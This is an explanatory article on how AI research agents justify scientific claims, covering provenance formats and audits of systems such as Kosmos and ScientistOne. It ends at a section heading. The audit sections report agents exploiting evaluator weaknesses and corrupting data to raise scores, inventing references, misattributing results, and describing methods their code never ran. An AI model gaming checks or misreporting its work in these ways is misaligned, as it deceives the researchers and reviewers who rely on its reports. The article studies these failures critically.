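# Evidence and Justification in AI Systems Used for Scientific Discovery

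## What does it mean for an AI system to justify a scientific claim?

Justifying a scientific claim means giving other people good reason to accept it, by pointing to a measurement, a calculation, a proof or an earlier result that they can examine. Until recently, only people did this. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now search the literature, analyse data, run experiments and write papers, and their output comes with citations, figures and code. These look just like the grounds a scientist would give, but a reader has to check several different things to find out whether they are good grounds.

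### The systems

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict which words come next, and it answers a question by making such predictions one after another. This training gives it a good deal of information about the world and an even better command of how to form sentences. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) explains that fluent text is therefore easier to produce than factual text, and that readers often take confident wording as a sign of accuracy.

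One common remedy is retrieval, in which the system searches a collection of documents before the model answers and gives the model the passages it finds along with the question. Many such searches turn each passage into a long list of numbers and rank passages by how closely their numbers match those of the question. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a paper showing that a treatment works and a paper showing that it fails share most of their vocabulary, so both rank high. It adds that similarity is symmetric, whereas support runs only from evidence to claim, and concludes that a search by similarity cannot represent support at all. That seems right about the search, but the language model still reads the passages afterwards and may well distinguish the favourable paper from the unfavourable one, although the search does not guarantee that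 it will.

A research agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as search, code and laboratory equipment to carry out research tasks. Rasheed and colleagues describe an agent that splits an aim into smaller tasks, writes and runs code, reads the error messages, tries again, and turns the results into a report. Often a second agent reviews the draft. An error in the plan affects every later step, and the reviewing agent may not catch it because it usually works from the same records as the writer. It can more easily detect a contradiction between two paragraphs than an analysis that answers the wrong question.

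An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades or checks the output of another system. For example, it might judge whether a passage supports a claim. This costs far less than paying an expert to do it. But the judge is still a language model, so someone has to compare its verdicts with those of competent people before relying on them.

Predictive scientific models differ in that they cite no papers and offer no argument for their answers. Each does one well-defined job, such as taking in the results of a blood test and putting out a number. The best-known is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It has predicted more than 200 million structures, and by the United Nations panel's count over 3 million researchers use them.

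### Finding an idea and justifying it

Philosophers have long distinguished how someone arrives at an idea from the reasons for accepting it. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), Hans Reichenbach called these the "context of discovery" and the "context of justification", terms that are still used. He observed that actual thinking is vague and skips steps, and that the greatest scientists have not let the rules of logic dictate how they reach their ideas. A mathematician who publishes a proof leaves out the false starts and gives readers an orderly version they can follow, which Reichenbach called a rational reconstruction.

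*On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts* (Aufrecht, 2018) uses Einstein to illustrate the usual reading of the distinction between discovery and justification. The details of his life belong to discovery, and the arguments and evidence for relativity belong to justification. The paper also quotes two questions from Sturm and Gigerenzer about any claim p: "How did someone come to accept that p?" and "Is p justified?" Discovery and justification can overlap in time, since a researcher can develop a theory and test it in the same week, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* notes. The separation is fairly recent. For Francis Bacon, in the seventeenth century, following the right procedure both produced a result and justified it. The view that an idea's merit does not depend on its origin became widespread only in the nineteenth century.

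An AI system that finds good ideas may still give poor grounds for them. Suppose an agent proposes a thousand drug targets and an outside laboratory later confirms six. Those six were good ideas, and the laboratory's measurements now justify them. But the agent's own reasons for proposing them may have been worthless, even though nobody had anything else to go on when choosing which targets to test. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, expects the gap between good ideas and good grounds to widen. If machines make hypotheses, software and analyses easy to produce, well-supported conclusions will remain scarce, because reasoning cannot replace a measurement that nobody has made.

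A tidy argument can still fail to justify its conclusion. On Aufrecht's reading of Reichenbach, a rational reconstruction may contain logical errors, and criticising it is a further task. The same is true of an agent's report, even one with a methods section and references. Richardson, in *Freedom in a Scientific Society*, adds that Reichenbach thought of justification as public, and that he used "control" in the sense of the German *kontrollieren*, to check. One of his examples is an engineer who sees an unexpected surge of current in a vacuum tube. The engineer does not believe it at first, so he checks the wires, batteries and screws, then swaps in a tube whose behaviour he already understands. Good grounds for a claim allow other people to check it in the same way.

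### An invented example

In this invented example, a research agent is asked to find substances in the blood that contribute to heart failure. It writes in its report, "High levels of protein Q in the blood raise the risk of heart failure (hazard ratio 1.40)." The agent cites one paper and one analysis notebook, a file that combines code, its results and written comments.

The hazard is the rate at which people who do not yet have heart failure develop it at a given moment. A hazard ratio divides the rate in one group by the rate in another, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. If 10 in every 1,000 people with low levels of protein Q develop heart failure in a year, a hazard ratio of 1.40 means that about 14 in every 1,000 people with high levels do. Because the hazard ratio compares rates, it differs slightly from the ratio of the proportions who develop heart failure over a long period.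 If those rates held steady for ten years, about 9.5% of people with low levels and 13.1% of people with high levels would develop heart failure, a ratio of 1.37.

A claim here is one statement in an AI system's output that is either true or false and that someone can check on its own. The agent's sentence makes two claims. The first is that protein Q is a cause of heart failure, as the word "raise" implies. The second is that the hazard is 1.40 times as high in people with high levels. Each claim has its own evidence, which is whatever bears on its truth, such as a passage in a paper, a data file, a log, a measurement, or a proof. The evidence for the causal claim is the cited paper, which reports that people who inherit gene variants that increase protein Q develop heart failure more often. Illness in later life cannot change the genes a person was born with, so this is better evidence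 of a cause than a high protein level in a patient would be. The evidence for the number is the notebook, in which the agent calculated it from the records of 6,000 adults.

Provenance is the record of where an item came from and what steps produced it. For the value 1.40, it would include the version of the data file, the code that ran on it and the people the agent excluded. An evidence chain is the recorded path from a claim, through any intermediate claims, to the evidence that supports it. DeBardeleben counts provenance as part of a scientific result, since a correct answer with a poor record may be unusable. An ordinary activity log is not enough because, as Rasheed and colleagues argue, it lists the searches and the code that ran, but not which piece of evidence was meant to support which claim, or why the agent chose one interpretation of a result over another.

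### Five questions

A reader of the sentence about protein Q can ask:

1. Does the cited item exist?
2. Does it support the claim?
3. Did the system rely on it?
4. Does the reported number come from the analysis described?
5. Is the evidence strong enough for the wording?

In a sound version of the report, the answer to all five questions is yes. The genetic study exists and shows what the agent takes it to show, the agent wrote the sentence because of it, the notebook's main analysis gives 1.40, and other research agrees. Any one of these answers can be no while the other four are still yes.

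An AI system may cite a paper that does not exist. For example, an agent may read a genetic study and use it properly, but then give the study's title with another article's authors and journal. The agent drew on real research, but readers can't find a paper that matches the reference. A system may also invent a paper entirely, in which case there is no text to support the claim and the system can't have relied on one. Both faults are easy to detect because a program can look up the reference in a catalogue. However, a reference to a real paper will pass this check even if the paper does not support the claim.

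Cited evidence supports a claim when, read on its own, it gives good reason to accept the claim. Suppose the agent cites a different paper, which is real and which it read and used as the basis for the word "raise". The study measured protein Q only in patients who already had heart failure, and found more of it in the sicker ones, so the disease could be increasing the protein. Suppose also that several genetic studies, none of which the agent cites, establish that protein Q is a cause. The claim is then true and fairly worded, but the cited paper still doesn't support it. This failure is easy to miss because a reader who follows the reference finds the protein and the disease discussed together. It can also build up over a whole paragraph. DeBardeleben warns that an explanation can combine many true statements and still end in a claim that the evidence does not support. For example, it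 could be true that protein Q is higher in patients, that strained heart muscle releases it, and that patients with more of it die sooner, even if the protein does no harm.

A system relied on a piece of evidence if changing that evidence would have changed its output. A citation is faithful when the system relied on the cited source for the claim. Suppose that the language model inside the agent had learned the link between protein Q and heart failure from its training text. The agent writes the sentence first, then searches for a source to support it and finds the genetic study. This is post-rationalisation, which means forming an answer first and attaching a fitting source afterwards. The paper exists and supports the claim, and the finished report would read the same if the agent had started from the paper. To detect the difference, someone has to interfere with the process, for instance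 by giving the agent an altered copy of the paper in which the gene variants have no effect on health. If "raise" still appears in the report, the agent did not rely on the paper for that claim.

Whether an agent bases its answer on a source or finds the source afterwards matters because it affects how the agent will handle other claims. How a sentence came about looks like a question of discovery, and Reichenbach held that nobody may object to a reconstruction merely because actual thinking did not follow it. He is more or less right for a reader with one claim and the time to study the paper, since the genetic study is equally good evidence either way. But where the training text was wrong or newer work has overturned it, an agent that follows its sources will change its answer, while one that adds citations afterwards will repeat the old answer and look for a paper to match. The second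 agent's good record on protein Q is therefore a poor guide to what it will do on other subjects. Even Reichenbach required a "postulate of correspondence" to tie the reconstruction to actual thinking.

The number can be wrong without affecting the causal claim, which rests on the genetic study. Suppose the notebook contains two analyses. A simple comparison of people with high and low levels gives a hazard ratio of 1.40, and a second analysis, which adjusts for age, blood pressure and kidney function, gives 1.15. The agent's report describes the second analysis but gives the result of the first. This is misattribution, which means reporting a value that exists in the records but belongs to another experiment, metric or run. Searching the notebook for "1.40" would not reveal the error, because the value is there, and rerunning the code would only reproduce both figures. Detecting the error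 requires a record that links each reported number to the run that produced it.

The remaining question is whether the evidence supports the claim's wording. Here the reference is correct, the paper read on its own gives good reason to think that protein Q is a cause, the agent relied on it, and the notebook's main analysis does give 1.40. But two larger genetic studies found no effect, so "may raise" would be defensible and "raise" is too strong. A reader could check every citation in the report without discovering this, because the agent did not cite those two studies. Judging the wording requires an assessment of what medical researchers call certainty of evidence, a graded judgement of how much trust a whole body of studies deserves on one question. Reporting the hazard ratio only as "1.40" would also suggest too much precision if the data were compatible with any value from 0.95 to 2.06,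 a range that includes 1.

The questions apply differently to a predictive model. Suppose a model takes a patient's blood results and outputs a 0.23 chance of heart failure within ten years. The output cites no source, so there is nothing to look up or read, and no way to test whether the model relied on it. People can still ask which version of the model and which blood sample produced the 0.23, and whether to take the figure at face value. The grounds for accepting it have to come from outside the answer, such as a record of how often patients with such a score developed heart failure. People disagree about whether such a record is enough when nobody can inspect how the model reached its number.

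## In what form can the evidence behind a claim be recorded?

Programmers have recorded the grounds for their programs' conclusions since the 1970s, and the form of the record determines which questions a reader can answer from it.

### Rule traces

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University wrote MYCIN, a program to help doctors identify the bacteria causing an infection and choose an antibiotic. Most of its medical knowledge was in the form of if-then rules from experts. According to one rule, if an organism was round and Gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), there was "strongly suggestive evidence" that it was Neisseria. The rule had a certainty factor of 0.8, which expressed how strongly to believe the conclusion if both conditions definitely held.

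Whenever MYCIN asked for information, the doctor could type WHY. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) gives an example in which the program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. In reply to WHY, it prints the rule it is trying to apply. The organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen, so if the patient did not catch it in hospital, it probably belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. A second WHY brings up the rule that requires the family. The command HOW shows where a fact came from. When the doctor asks how MYCIN established the organism's oxygen needs, it cites rule 27, and when asked about the staining result, it replies that the doctor supplied it in answer to question 11.

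The program took these answers from a "history tree" that it built as it ran. Each node held a goal, such as identifying the organism, along with the rules MYCIN had tried and whether each had succeeded. Because MYCIN reached its conclusions by applying those rules, the tree accurately recorded what it had relied on.

But the tree could not justify the rules. Clancey discovered this when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, as he describes in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*. One rule was not to prescribe tetracycline to a child under eight. The drug builds up in developing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth, but nobody had put that reason into the program, so a student could see only the rule. The order of MYCIN's questions was also unexplained, and often depended on the order in which people had entered the rules. In terms of the protein Q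 example, the evidence chain stopped at an expert's opinion, one step short of the evidence.

### Adam and Eve

*Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes Adam, a laboratory robot that formed hypotheses about yeast, tested them and interpreted the results. Yeast is known to have some enzymes whose genes nobody had identified, and Adam looked for those genes. It wrote each hypothesis as a statement in formal logic, such as encodesORFtoEC('YBR166C', '1.1.1.25'), which means that gene YBR166C encodes the enzyme with catalogue number 1.1.1.25. It then used a logical model of yeast metabolism to predict that adding a certain compound would affect the growth of yeast that lacks the gene. To test this, Adam grew that strain and normal yeast, each with and without the compound, and compared the growth curves.

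Adam's designers created a vocabulary called LABORS to describe these experiments. *On the formalization and reuse of scientific research* notes that the robot could have logged every movement it made. The designers kept what they considered essential, including the plate layout, the expected results and the actual results. They wrote the record in Datalog, a logic language that lets a program draw inferences from stored facts. The record formed a tree ten levels deep with over 10,000 units. According to *The automation of science* (2009), it covers 6.6 million measurements of yeast growth. A reader can start from a conclusion about one gene and trace it down to the individual readings.

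Adam tested 20 hypotheses and confirmed 12. Its makers verified three of those conclusions by hand and found support for six more in the literature. But Adam got one gene, YIL033C, wrong. It predicted that the gene encoded an enzyme called a glutaminase, ran tests with 11 compounds, and took the results as confirmation. The gene actually encodes part of a protein kinase, which regulates metabolism and could have produced the same growth pattern. Adam's model of yeast left out this kind of regulation, so Adam did not generate the alternative hypothesis. Sparkes and colleagues say the gene may do both jobs. Aberystwyth University's *Supporting Online Material for the paper "The Automation of Science"* includes the Datalog files for YIL033C and the other 19 genes. Even if every entry in the YIL033C file were accurate, the conclusion would still be unsafe because the file omits the rival explanation.

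Adam's successor, Eve, began as a robot for drug discovery. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) reports that researchers at Chalmers University of Technology have added language models and automated reasoning to Eve. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes the new version. A logic program searches about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast for patterns, and a statistical model links the patterns to measured levels of amino acids. This produced 1,933 hypotheses. Language models then design experiments and robots carry them out, though people still check the plans for safety and move some of the plates. The system stores the hypotheses, plans, results, and every language model query and response in a graph database, which holds items and the links between them.

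Each hypothesis has the form implies(A, B), where A is a state of the yeast that the laboratory can bring about and B is one it can measure. For example, A might be a low level of arginine inside the cells and B greater resistance to caffeine. Hypotheses and results use the same vocabulary, so the system can look for existing data before it runs a new experiment. One hypothesis was that more proline would make yeast less resistant to formic acid. Proline had already been a control in an experiment on another compound, and those data showed no fall in resistance. The researchers could therefore give the hypothesis a low priority without testing it again.

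The form implies(A, B) also makes it easier to see which part of a hypothesis failed. Adding glutamate to yeast made spermine more harmful, as predicted, but did not clearly raise the level of glutamate inside the cells. The experiment therefore supports a claim about adding glutamate but not one about glutamate inside the cells. Brunnsåker and colleagues suspect that a product of glutamate is responsible.

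Their article also shows how easily the origin of an idea can get lost in ordinary prose. The main text traces a hypothesis about formic acid to the data from hypothesis 3, while a note to the summary table traces it to hypothesis 4. Of the two, only hypothesis 3 involved formic acid, so the main text is probably right. A stored link from the hypothesis to its data would settle the question.

### Formats for any subject

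Adam and Eve needed vocabularies for yeast experiments. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a general model of provenance called PROV. It has three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as a data file, a paper or a sentence. An activity is something that happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities, such as running an analysis. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility for an entity or activity. In simplified PROV notation, the version of the protein Q report that took its 1.40 from the wrong analysis might look like this:

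```
used(simple_analysis, patient_records_v3)
wasGeneratedBy(ratio_1.40, simple_analysis)
used(writing, ratio_1.40)
used(writing, genetic_study)
wasGeneratedBy(sentence, writing)
wasDerivedFrom(sentence, ratio_1.40)
wasAssociatedWith(simple_analysis, research_agent)
wasAttributedTo(sentence, research_agent)
actedOnBehalfOf(research_agent, laboratory_head)
```

A reader can follow the links back from the sentence to the 1.40 and then to the simple analysis, and so can easily see that the report misattributes the number to the adjusted analysis. If a hospital withdraws version 3 of the patient records, a program can follow the links forward to list every result that depends on that version.

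However, PROV has no standard relation for support. The line used(writing, genetic_study) would be the same even if the study had found that protein Q has no effect. A laboratory can add its own relation, but other laboratories' software will not be able to interpret it.

Nanopublications come closer to recording the claim itself. Each one is a very small publication with three parts. The assertion is a single computer-readable claim, such as "protein Q – raises the risk of – heart failure". The provenance part records where the assertion came from, such as the genetic study and the method it used. The publication information records who created the nanopublication and when, so the scientist who made a discovery is listed separately from the person or program that later entered it into a database. Biological databases have released millions of nanopublications. A reader can collect every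 assertion about protein Q and discard those from a source they distrust. But an assertion made up of only a subject, a relation and an object leaves little room for qualifications, such as the age of the people studied.

The Evidence and Conclusion Ontology is a standard list of types of evidence for use in biological databases. A curator who records what a gene does can add a term for the kind of evidence and specify whether a person or a program drew the conclusion. This is useful for work like Adam's, whose hypotheses came from similarities between yeast genes and the genes of other organisms, and whose conclusions came from growing yeast with a gene missing. The ontology has separate terms for these two kinds of evidence, so a reader can exclude every claim that rests on similarity alone. However, the terms do not grade the evidence, so a careless experiment gets the same label as a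 careful one.

### Claims as separate objects

In an agent's report, a claim is normally part of a paragraph. Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, propose storing each claim as an object with its own identifier. The object points to the claim's evidence and can include an "evidence binding", which specifies the field the agent read, the value it found there and the comparison it made. A verifier (which may be a program or a person) then adds a result such as "supported", "contradicted" or "needs human review". In one of their examples, a draft gives a score of 87.4, but the verifier finds 84.7 in the file that the claim cites. A reviewer can find the error by searching for all the claims that failed, without reading thousands of model calls.

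The binding would also help in checking the claim about protein Q. If it specifies the adjusted analysis, the checker finds 1.15 there instead of 1.40, and the claim fails the check.

Yin and colleagues want these records to be permanent. A later verifier may disagree with an earlier one but cannot overwrite its result, and a claim that the agent withdraws stays in the log. Every claim in the final report must have an evidence binding, a failed check or an explicit "unsupported" label. If a laboratory hides confidential data, the log must still show that the data existed, so that reviewers can tell private evidence from missing evidence. Yin and colleagues report no implementation or test of this design. They sensibly suggest timing reviewers as they look for unsupported claims with and without such a record. They leave open how finely to divide an agent's work into objects.

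Rasheed and colleagues propose a graph with nodes for sources, steps of reasoning and claims. Its links have types, including "supports" and "contradicts", and each "supports" link carries a strength from 0 to 1. From this graph they define four measures:

- Provenance coverage is the share of claims that have a complete path back to a source.
- Provenance soundness is the share of citations whose strength of support exceeds a chosen threshold.
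- Contradiction transparency is the share of the contradictions between sources that the system reports.
- Audit effort is the average time an expert needs to verify a claim.

If a report makes ten claims and eight have complete paths, its coverage is 0.8. If 9 of its 12 citations pass the threshold, its soundness is 0.75, and if it mentions one of four contradictions among its sources, its transparency is 0.25. Transparency covers only the sources that the agent retrieved, so if the agent never found the two larger genetic studies that saw no effect of protein Q, leaving them out would not lower the score. Rasheed and colleagues work through an example but do not measure any existing agent this way, so the proposal remains untested too.

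Some developers have built software around such records. *ResearchLoop* (2026) describes a system that keeps a ledger of claims and does not let an agent promote a claim until it passes a gate. The gate is a list of the files a claim needs and how to inspect them, written by people or specified by a protocol. A program applies the list mechanically, so the agent cannot persuade it to make an exception, but weak claims will still pass if the list requires too little. The research agents ScientistOne and Xcientist also keep evidence chains.

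*ClaimGarden* deals with evidence that changes after an agent has used it. The system links each claim to a particular version of a database, paper, computation or laboratory result, and checks the claim again when a new version appears. Verifiers recommend a new status for the claim, a written policy determines the final status, and that status determines whether the claim can go into a manuscript. In a demonstration on protein structures, the system narrowed a claim about how many structures were available in response to new data, and blocked another claim that presented a prediction as an experimental result. *ClaimGarden* states that the system "does not certify truth", and the demonstration, which covers one field, does not establish how often the system's decisions are right.

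### Weak evidence and unused evidence

Even a complete record may lead to poor evidence. If a study of protein Q measured the wrong patients, a binding can still point to the correct row of its results, and a verifier that compares the number in the claim with the number in that row will mark the claim "supported". *Trustworthy Agentic AI in Bioinformatics* makes a similar point about other safeguards, noting that code that runs without errors may belong to a badly designed study and that several agents can agree on a conclusion nobody has tested in a laboratory. A record does show a critic where to look. For example, a biologist who knows about kinases can use Adam's file on YIL033C to see which growth curves to reinterpret.

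A record may also list evidence that had no effect on the answer. MYCIN avoided this problem because its trace consisted of the rules that produced its conclusions. The "reasoning" in a language model's provenance graph is text that the model wrote, and it may not reflect the calculations that produced the answer. An agent could open the genetic study, log it, fill in the evidence binding and write a plausible step of reasoning, yet still take its sentence about protein Q from its training text. Timestamps can show that the agent opened the study before it wrote the sentence, but checking whether the study affected the sentence requires a test with an altered copy.

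## Do systems that keep evidence chains make better-supported claims?

Many of the record formats above are proposals or small demonstrations, but three research agents that link their claims to evidence have been tested on a larger scale. Experts judged whether statements by Kosmos were true. Google's researchers checked whether ScientistOne's papers matched its code and whether the papers' references existed. Only the Xcientist test was meant to measure how well the evidence supported the claims. Each system's developers designed its test.

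### Kosmos

*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a research agent of the same name from Edison Scientific. A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a broad objective, and it works alone for up to 12 hours. In an average run it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. Earlier agents lost coherence long before that point. To avoid this, Kosmos keeps its findings in a "world model", a structured store of information that all its agents share. In each cycle it carries out up to ten tasks, which are either data analyses or literature searches. It adds a summary of each result to the world model, which it then uses to choose the next tasks. At the end, it writes three or four reports in which every statement links to a paper or to the notebook that produced it.

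Such a link can lead to real evidence that is too weak for the claim. In one run, Kosmos analysed chemicals from the brains of mice whose bodies had cooled in a way that protects the brain. Some ingredients of nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, had decreased, while several finished nucleotides had increased. Kosmos concluded that the cells were recycling old material, as the scientists who collected the data had also concluded in work not yet public. But Kosmos also ruled out the possibility that the cells were making more nucleotides from scratch. Mitchener and colleagues do not regard that second conclusion as definitive, because the data showed only how much of each chemical was present, not how fast cells were making it.

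To measure accuracy, the developers took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to mark each one "supported" or "refuted". The scientists checked statements from data analysis by independently analysing the same data, and statements from the literature by searching the literature. They judged 79.4% of all the statements accurate. By type, they judged accurate 85.5% of data analysis statements, 82.1% of literature statements and 57.9% of synthesis statements, which interpreted or combined results. These percentages fit counts of 47 out of 55, 23 out of 28 and 11 out of 19. With only 19 synthesis statements, the true rate for that type could plausibly be between about 36% and 77%.

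Although statements that passed were labelled "supported", the check measured whether they were true, not whether the cited evidence supported them. The evaluators did not see the notebooks or papers that Kosmos cited, and they were instructed not to follow the links. A statement could therefore pass even if its citation led to an irrelevant paper. It could also be refuted even if it matched the notebook it cited, which may have happened to one statement that reported a very strong negative correlation between carnosine, a small molecule found in the brain, and a type of membrane fat. The scientist who repeated the analysis found a weak correlation that could easily be due to chance, and suspected that Kosmos had mixed up the values for some of the mice. If so, the notebook probably contains the same wrong correlation.

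The evaluation of the synthesis statements came closer to testing whether claims were supported. Evaluators received a summary of the relevant results, which they had to assume was correct, and judged whether each statement was a reasonable inference from it. In one case, the membranes of cooled mice contained a slightly larger share of polyunsaturated fats than those of mice kept warm, with untreated mice in between. Kosmos inferred that the brain was adjusting its membranes to the cold, but the evaluator doubted that such a small difference meant anything. About two in five of the synthesis statements failed. The mistakes were in the reasoning from the results, so better links to those results would not have prevented them.

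The criteria were fairly lenient. A statement about the literature could pass if some parts had support and others were ambiguous, and numbers from a repeated analysis did not have to match exactly. The check also had no comparison group, such as the same agent without links, so it does not show whether keeping an evidence chain made Kosmos more accurate. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that Kosmos tends to make claims that are too strong and that no automated method can reliably identify which of its claims are accurate. An expert still has to work through the approximately 25 claims involved in each discovery it reports.

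*OpenScientist* (Roberts, Abrams and colleagues, 2026) tested an open-source agent for medical research on data about multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Unlike the Kosmos check, the test included randomised controls in which there should be no real pattern to find. Such controls can expose an agent that finds patterns in any data. The agent distinguished the real signal from the controls, and its hypotheses held up in a separate group of patients. But this was one of four case studies in which experts judged the agent's discoveries, so the evidence again concerns its conclusions more than the links in the evidence chain behind them.

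### How ScientistOne checks its own drafts

Google's researchers built ScientistOne to meet a standard they call Chain-of-Evidence. Meng and Pfister (2026), in *Science One Framework*, explain that it has two requirements. Every claim must have a recorded evidence chain, and the chain must genuinely support the claim. The PROV format records only the first of these. The standard covers four types of claim:

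- A reference must lead to a real paper.
- A reported number must lead to a result, such as a line in an experiment's log.
- A description of a method must lead to the code that ran.
- A conclusion must lead to the results behind it.

ScientistOne, which Meng and Pfister call an experimental prototype, begins by collecting papers through Semantic Scholar, an online catalogue. It then writes several computer programs to solve the problem it has been set and uses a separate program, the evaluator, to score them. Once it has a solution, it writes a paper in five steps:

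1. A language model reads the logs, scores, code and notes on the literature. It drafts an outline in which each factual claim has a tag that identifies its evidence, such as line 212 of the log.
2. An ordinary program checks the tags by fixed rules. It confirms that each file exists and that the main score matches the best run, and it labels each claim supported, partly supported or unsupported.
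3. A language model acts as a critic and looks for contradictions, missing comparisons and claims that are too strong for their evidence.
4. A language model rewrites the outline, dropping or softening the claims that failed. The system can repeat steps 2 to 4 once, and it abandons the paper if too few claims have support.
5. The system writes the full text and tags each sentence that contains a number or a citation. A final verifier compares these sentences with their evidence, and the system corrects those that fail.

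The verifier has a different rule for each kind of claim. It checks that a number is within 5% of the one in the log. For a citation, it asks an LLM judge whether the abstract of the cited paper supports the sentence. For a description of a method, it measures how much the wording overlaps with the relevant part of the log.

In the protein Q report, a tag for the adjusted analysis would reveal that the hazard ratio was wrong, just as an evidence binding would. But if the tag pointed to the simple analysis, the numbers would match, and the verifier could miss that the text described the adjusted one. The citation rule would probably catch a paper on a different subject, but it would miss a limitation stated only in the paper's body, because the judge reads only the abstract.

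Across 15 papers, the verifier checked 639 claims that contained numbers, and 627 of them (98%) matched their tags. At most four of the other 12 were real mismatches. The rest were verifier errors, and in one case it mistook the "80" in a description of an 80-gigabyte processor for an experimental result. However, the system uses the same verifier to decide which sentences to correct, so we would expect a high pass rate.

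Words are harder to check than numbers because the verifier has no log entry to compare with a phrase such as "near-optimal". Some of ScientistOne's papers exaggerated their results with such phrases, while others described similar results with more restraint. The developers used an automated reviewer, which gave scores of 1, 3 and 8 out of 10 to three papers on the same task. They attribute the low scores to claims that the verifier missed.

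Conclusions are a similar problem. They are one of the standard's four types of claim, but the verifier has no separate rule for them, and the developers describe checking them as an open problem. People also draw conclusions that their results don't support. *ScientistOne*, by Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, states that all the systems it compared matched or exceeded human experts on five tasks, but its own table contradicts this. On a task to minimise the cost of copying data between cloud services, the human solution scored 626.24 and one agent scored 734.28, which is worse.

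ScientistOne uses its evidence tags mainly to correct its own drafts, and it strips them from the text when a draft passes. Readers of the finished paper see ordinary citations and numbers and cannot trace a claim to a line in the log, whereas readers of a Kosmos report can follow a link to a notebook. Meng and colleagues have published 21 of the papers along with the code for their solutions, so outsiders can still rerun the code.

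### The audit of 75 papers

Google's researchers compared ScientistOne with four other agents: AI Scientist v2 from the company Sakana AI, AutoResearchClaw, DeepScientist and AI-Researcher. Each agent wrote 15 papers, three on each of five computing problems, and all of them used the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers then ran four checks on every paper. They reran the code to see whether it gave the reported score. They looked for code that broke the rules of the task, for example by exploiting a weakness in the evaluator. They searched catalogues for each reference, and they compared the description of the method with the code. Meng and colleagues report these results:

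| System | Score reproduced | Broke the rules | Invented references | Method matched code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

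The first column covers only 12 papers per system because the score on one task depends on the speed of the computer.

One of the failures in that column is a misattributed score. A paper by AI Scientist v2 reported a score of 25.39, but the code the system had chosen as its solution scored 22.79. The higher score was real but came from an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one part of a method to find out what that part contributes. The language model that wrote the paper had received summaries of all the experiments and took the score from the wrong one. The same thing happened in three other papers, one of which reported a score that was too low. As with the 1.40 in the protein Q report, searching for the number would not have revealed the mistake.

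The results for references are weaker evidence that evidence chains help. Meng and Pfister contrast ScientistOne, which invented no references, with systems that invented as many as 21% of theirs. But AI Scientist v2 also invented none, and it does not keep evidence chains of this kind. Both systems take their references from a catalogue. DeepScientist had search tools and instructions to use them, but in all 15 runs it wrote its references from memory instead. AutoResearchClaw's three invented references were copies of a single entry in a list that people had compiled by hand, and that entry gave a real paper the wrong title. An agent can therefore avoid inventing references by looking them up. The audit also checked only whether cited papers exist, and did not measure how often they supported the sentences that cited them.

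Comparing the described methods with the code is more informative, since a reader of the paper alone could not detect these errors. One paper by AutoResearchClaw described three special features of an algorithm called STAR, none of which were in the code, although the paper's reported score was within about 3% of the true one. AutoResearchClaw did badly on this check because its writing stage had no access to how the code worked. ScientistOne's writing stage has that access, which probably helps. Even so, AI-Researcher's descriptions matched its code in 12 of 15 papers, and with so few papers, the difference between that and ScientistOne's 14 could easily be due to chance.

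ScientistOne failed this check once, and its own verifier missed the failure. Its paper described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but the code followed fixed rules and never called a language model. Meng and Pfister use the same phrase as an example of what the other systems wrote, but don't mention that it also appeared in ScientistOne's paper.

LLM judges decided the results in two columns of the audit's results table, and they missed at least one violation by ScientistOne. One task was to rearrange a data table so that a language model could reuse more of its earlier work. AI-Researcher raised its score by moving values into the wrong columns, which corrupted the data. DeepScientist and ScientistOne each produced a paper that used the same trick, but the audit counted a violation only if a majority of the five judges objected. Two objected to DeepScientist's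 paper and one to ScientistOne's. The developers disclose this, but the results table still lists 0 violations out of 15 for ScientistOne.

The judgements about methods may be even less stable. People reviewed every failure flagged by the other three checks, but only a sample of the judgements about methods. Another version of the audit, which covered 60 papers from four systems, found that the method matched the code in 7 of ScientistOne's 15 papers. The higher figure of 14 could reflect a better system, different judging or both.

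The comparison may also be unfair to the other agents, since Google's researchers had to adapt them to tasks they were not designed for. AI Scientist v2 was set up to train neural networks, so the researchers rewrote many of its instructions. The files it submitted contained a lot of code besides the solution, so Meng and colleagues advise against comparing it with the others on rule-breaking or methods. The researchers also chose which version of its code to audit by a different rule from the one its writing stage used. As a result, in all 15 runs the auditors examined a different algorithm from the one the system's paper drew on. Meng and colleagues still consider the check on its scores valid, but the mismatch is a reason for some doubt about that result too.

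Some of the findings depend little on judgement, because anyone can rerun a program or search a catalogue for a cited paper. ScientistOne did well on both checks. But the same group wrote the standard, built ScientistOne to meet it and chose the checks. The five systems also differ in many ways besides their records, so the audit cannot show how much of ScientistOne's advantage comes from its evidence chains.

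### Xcientist and claim drift

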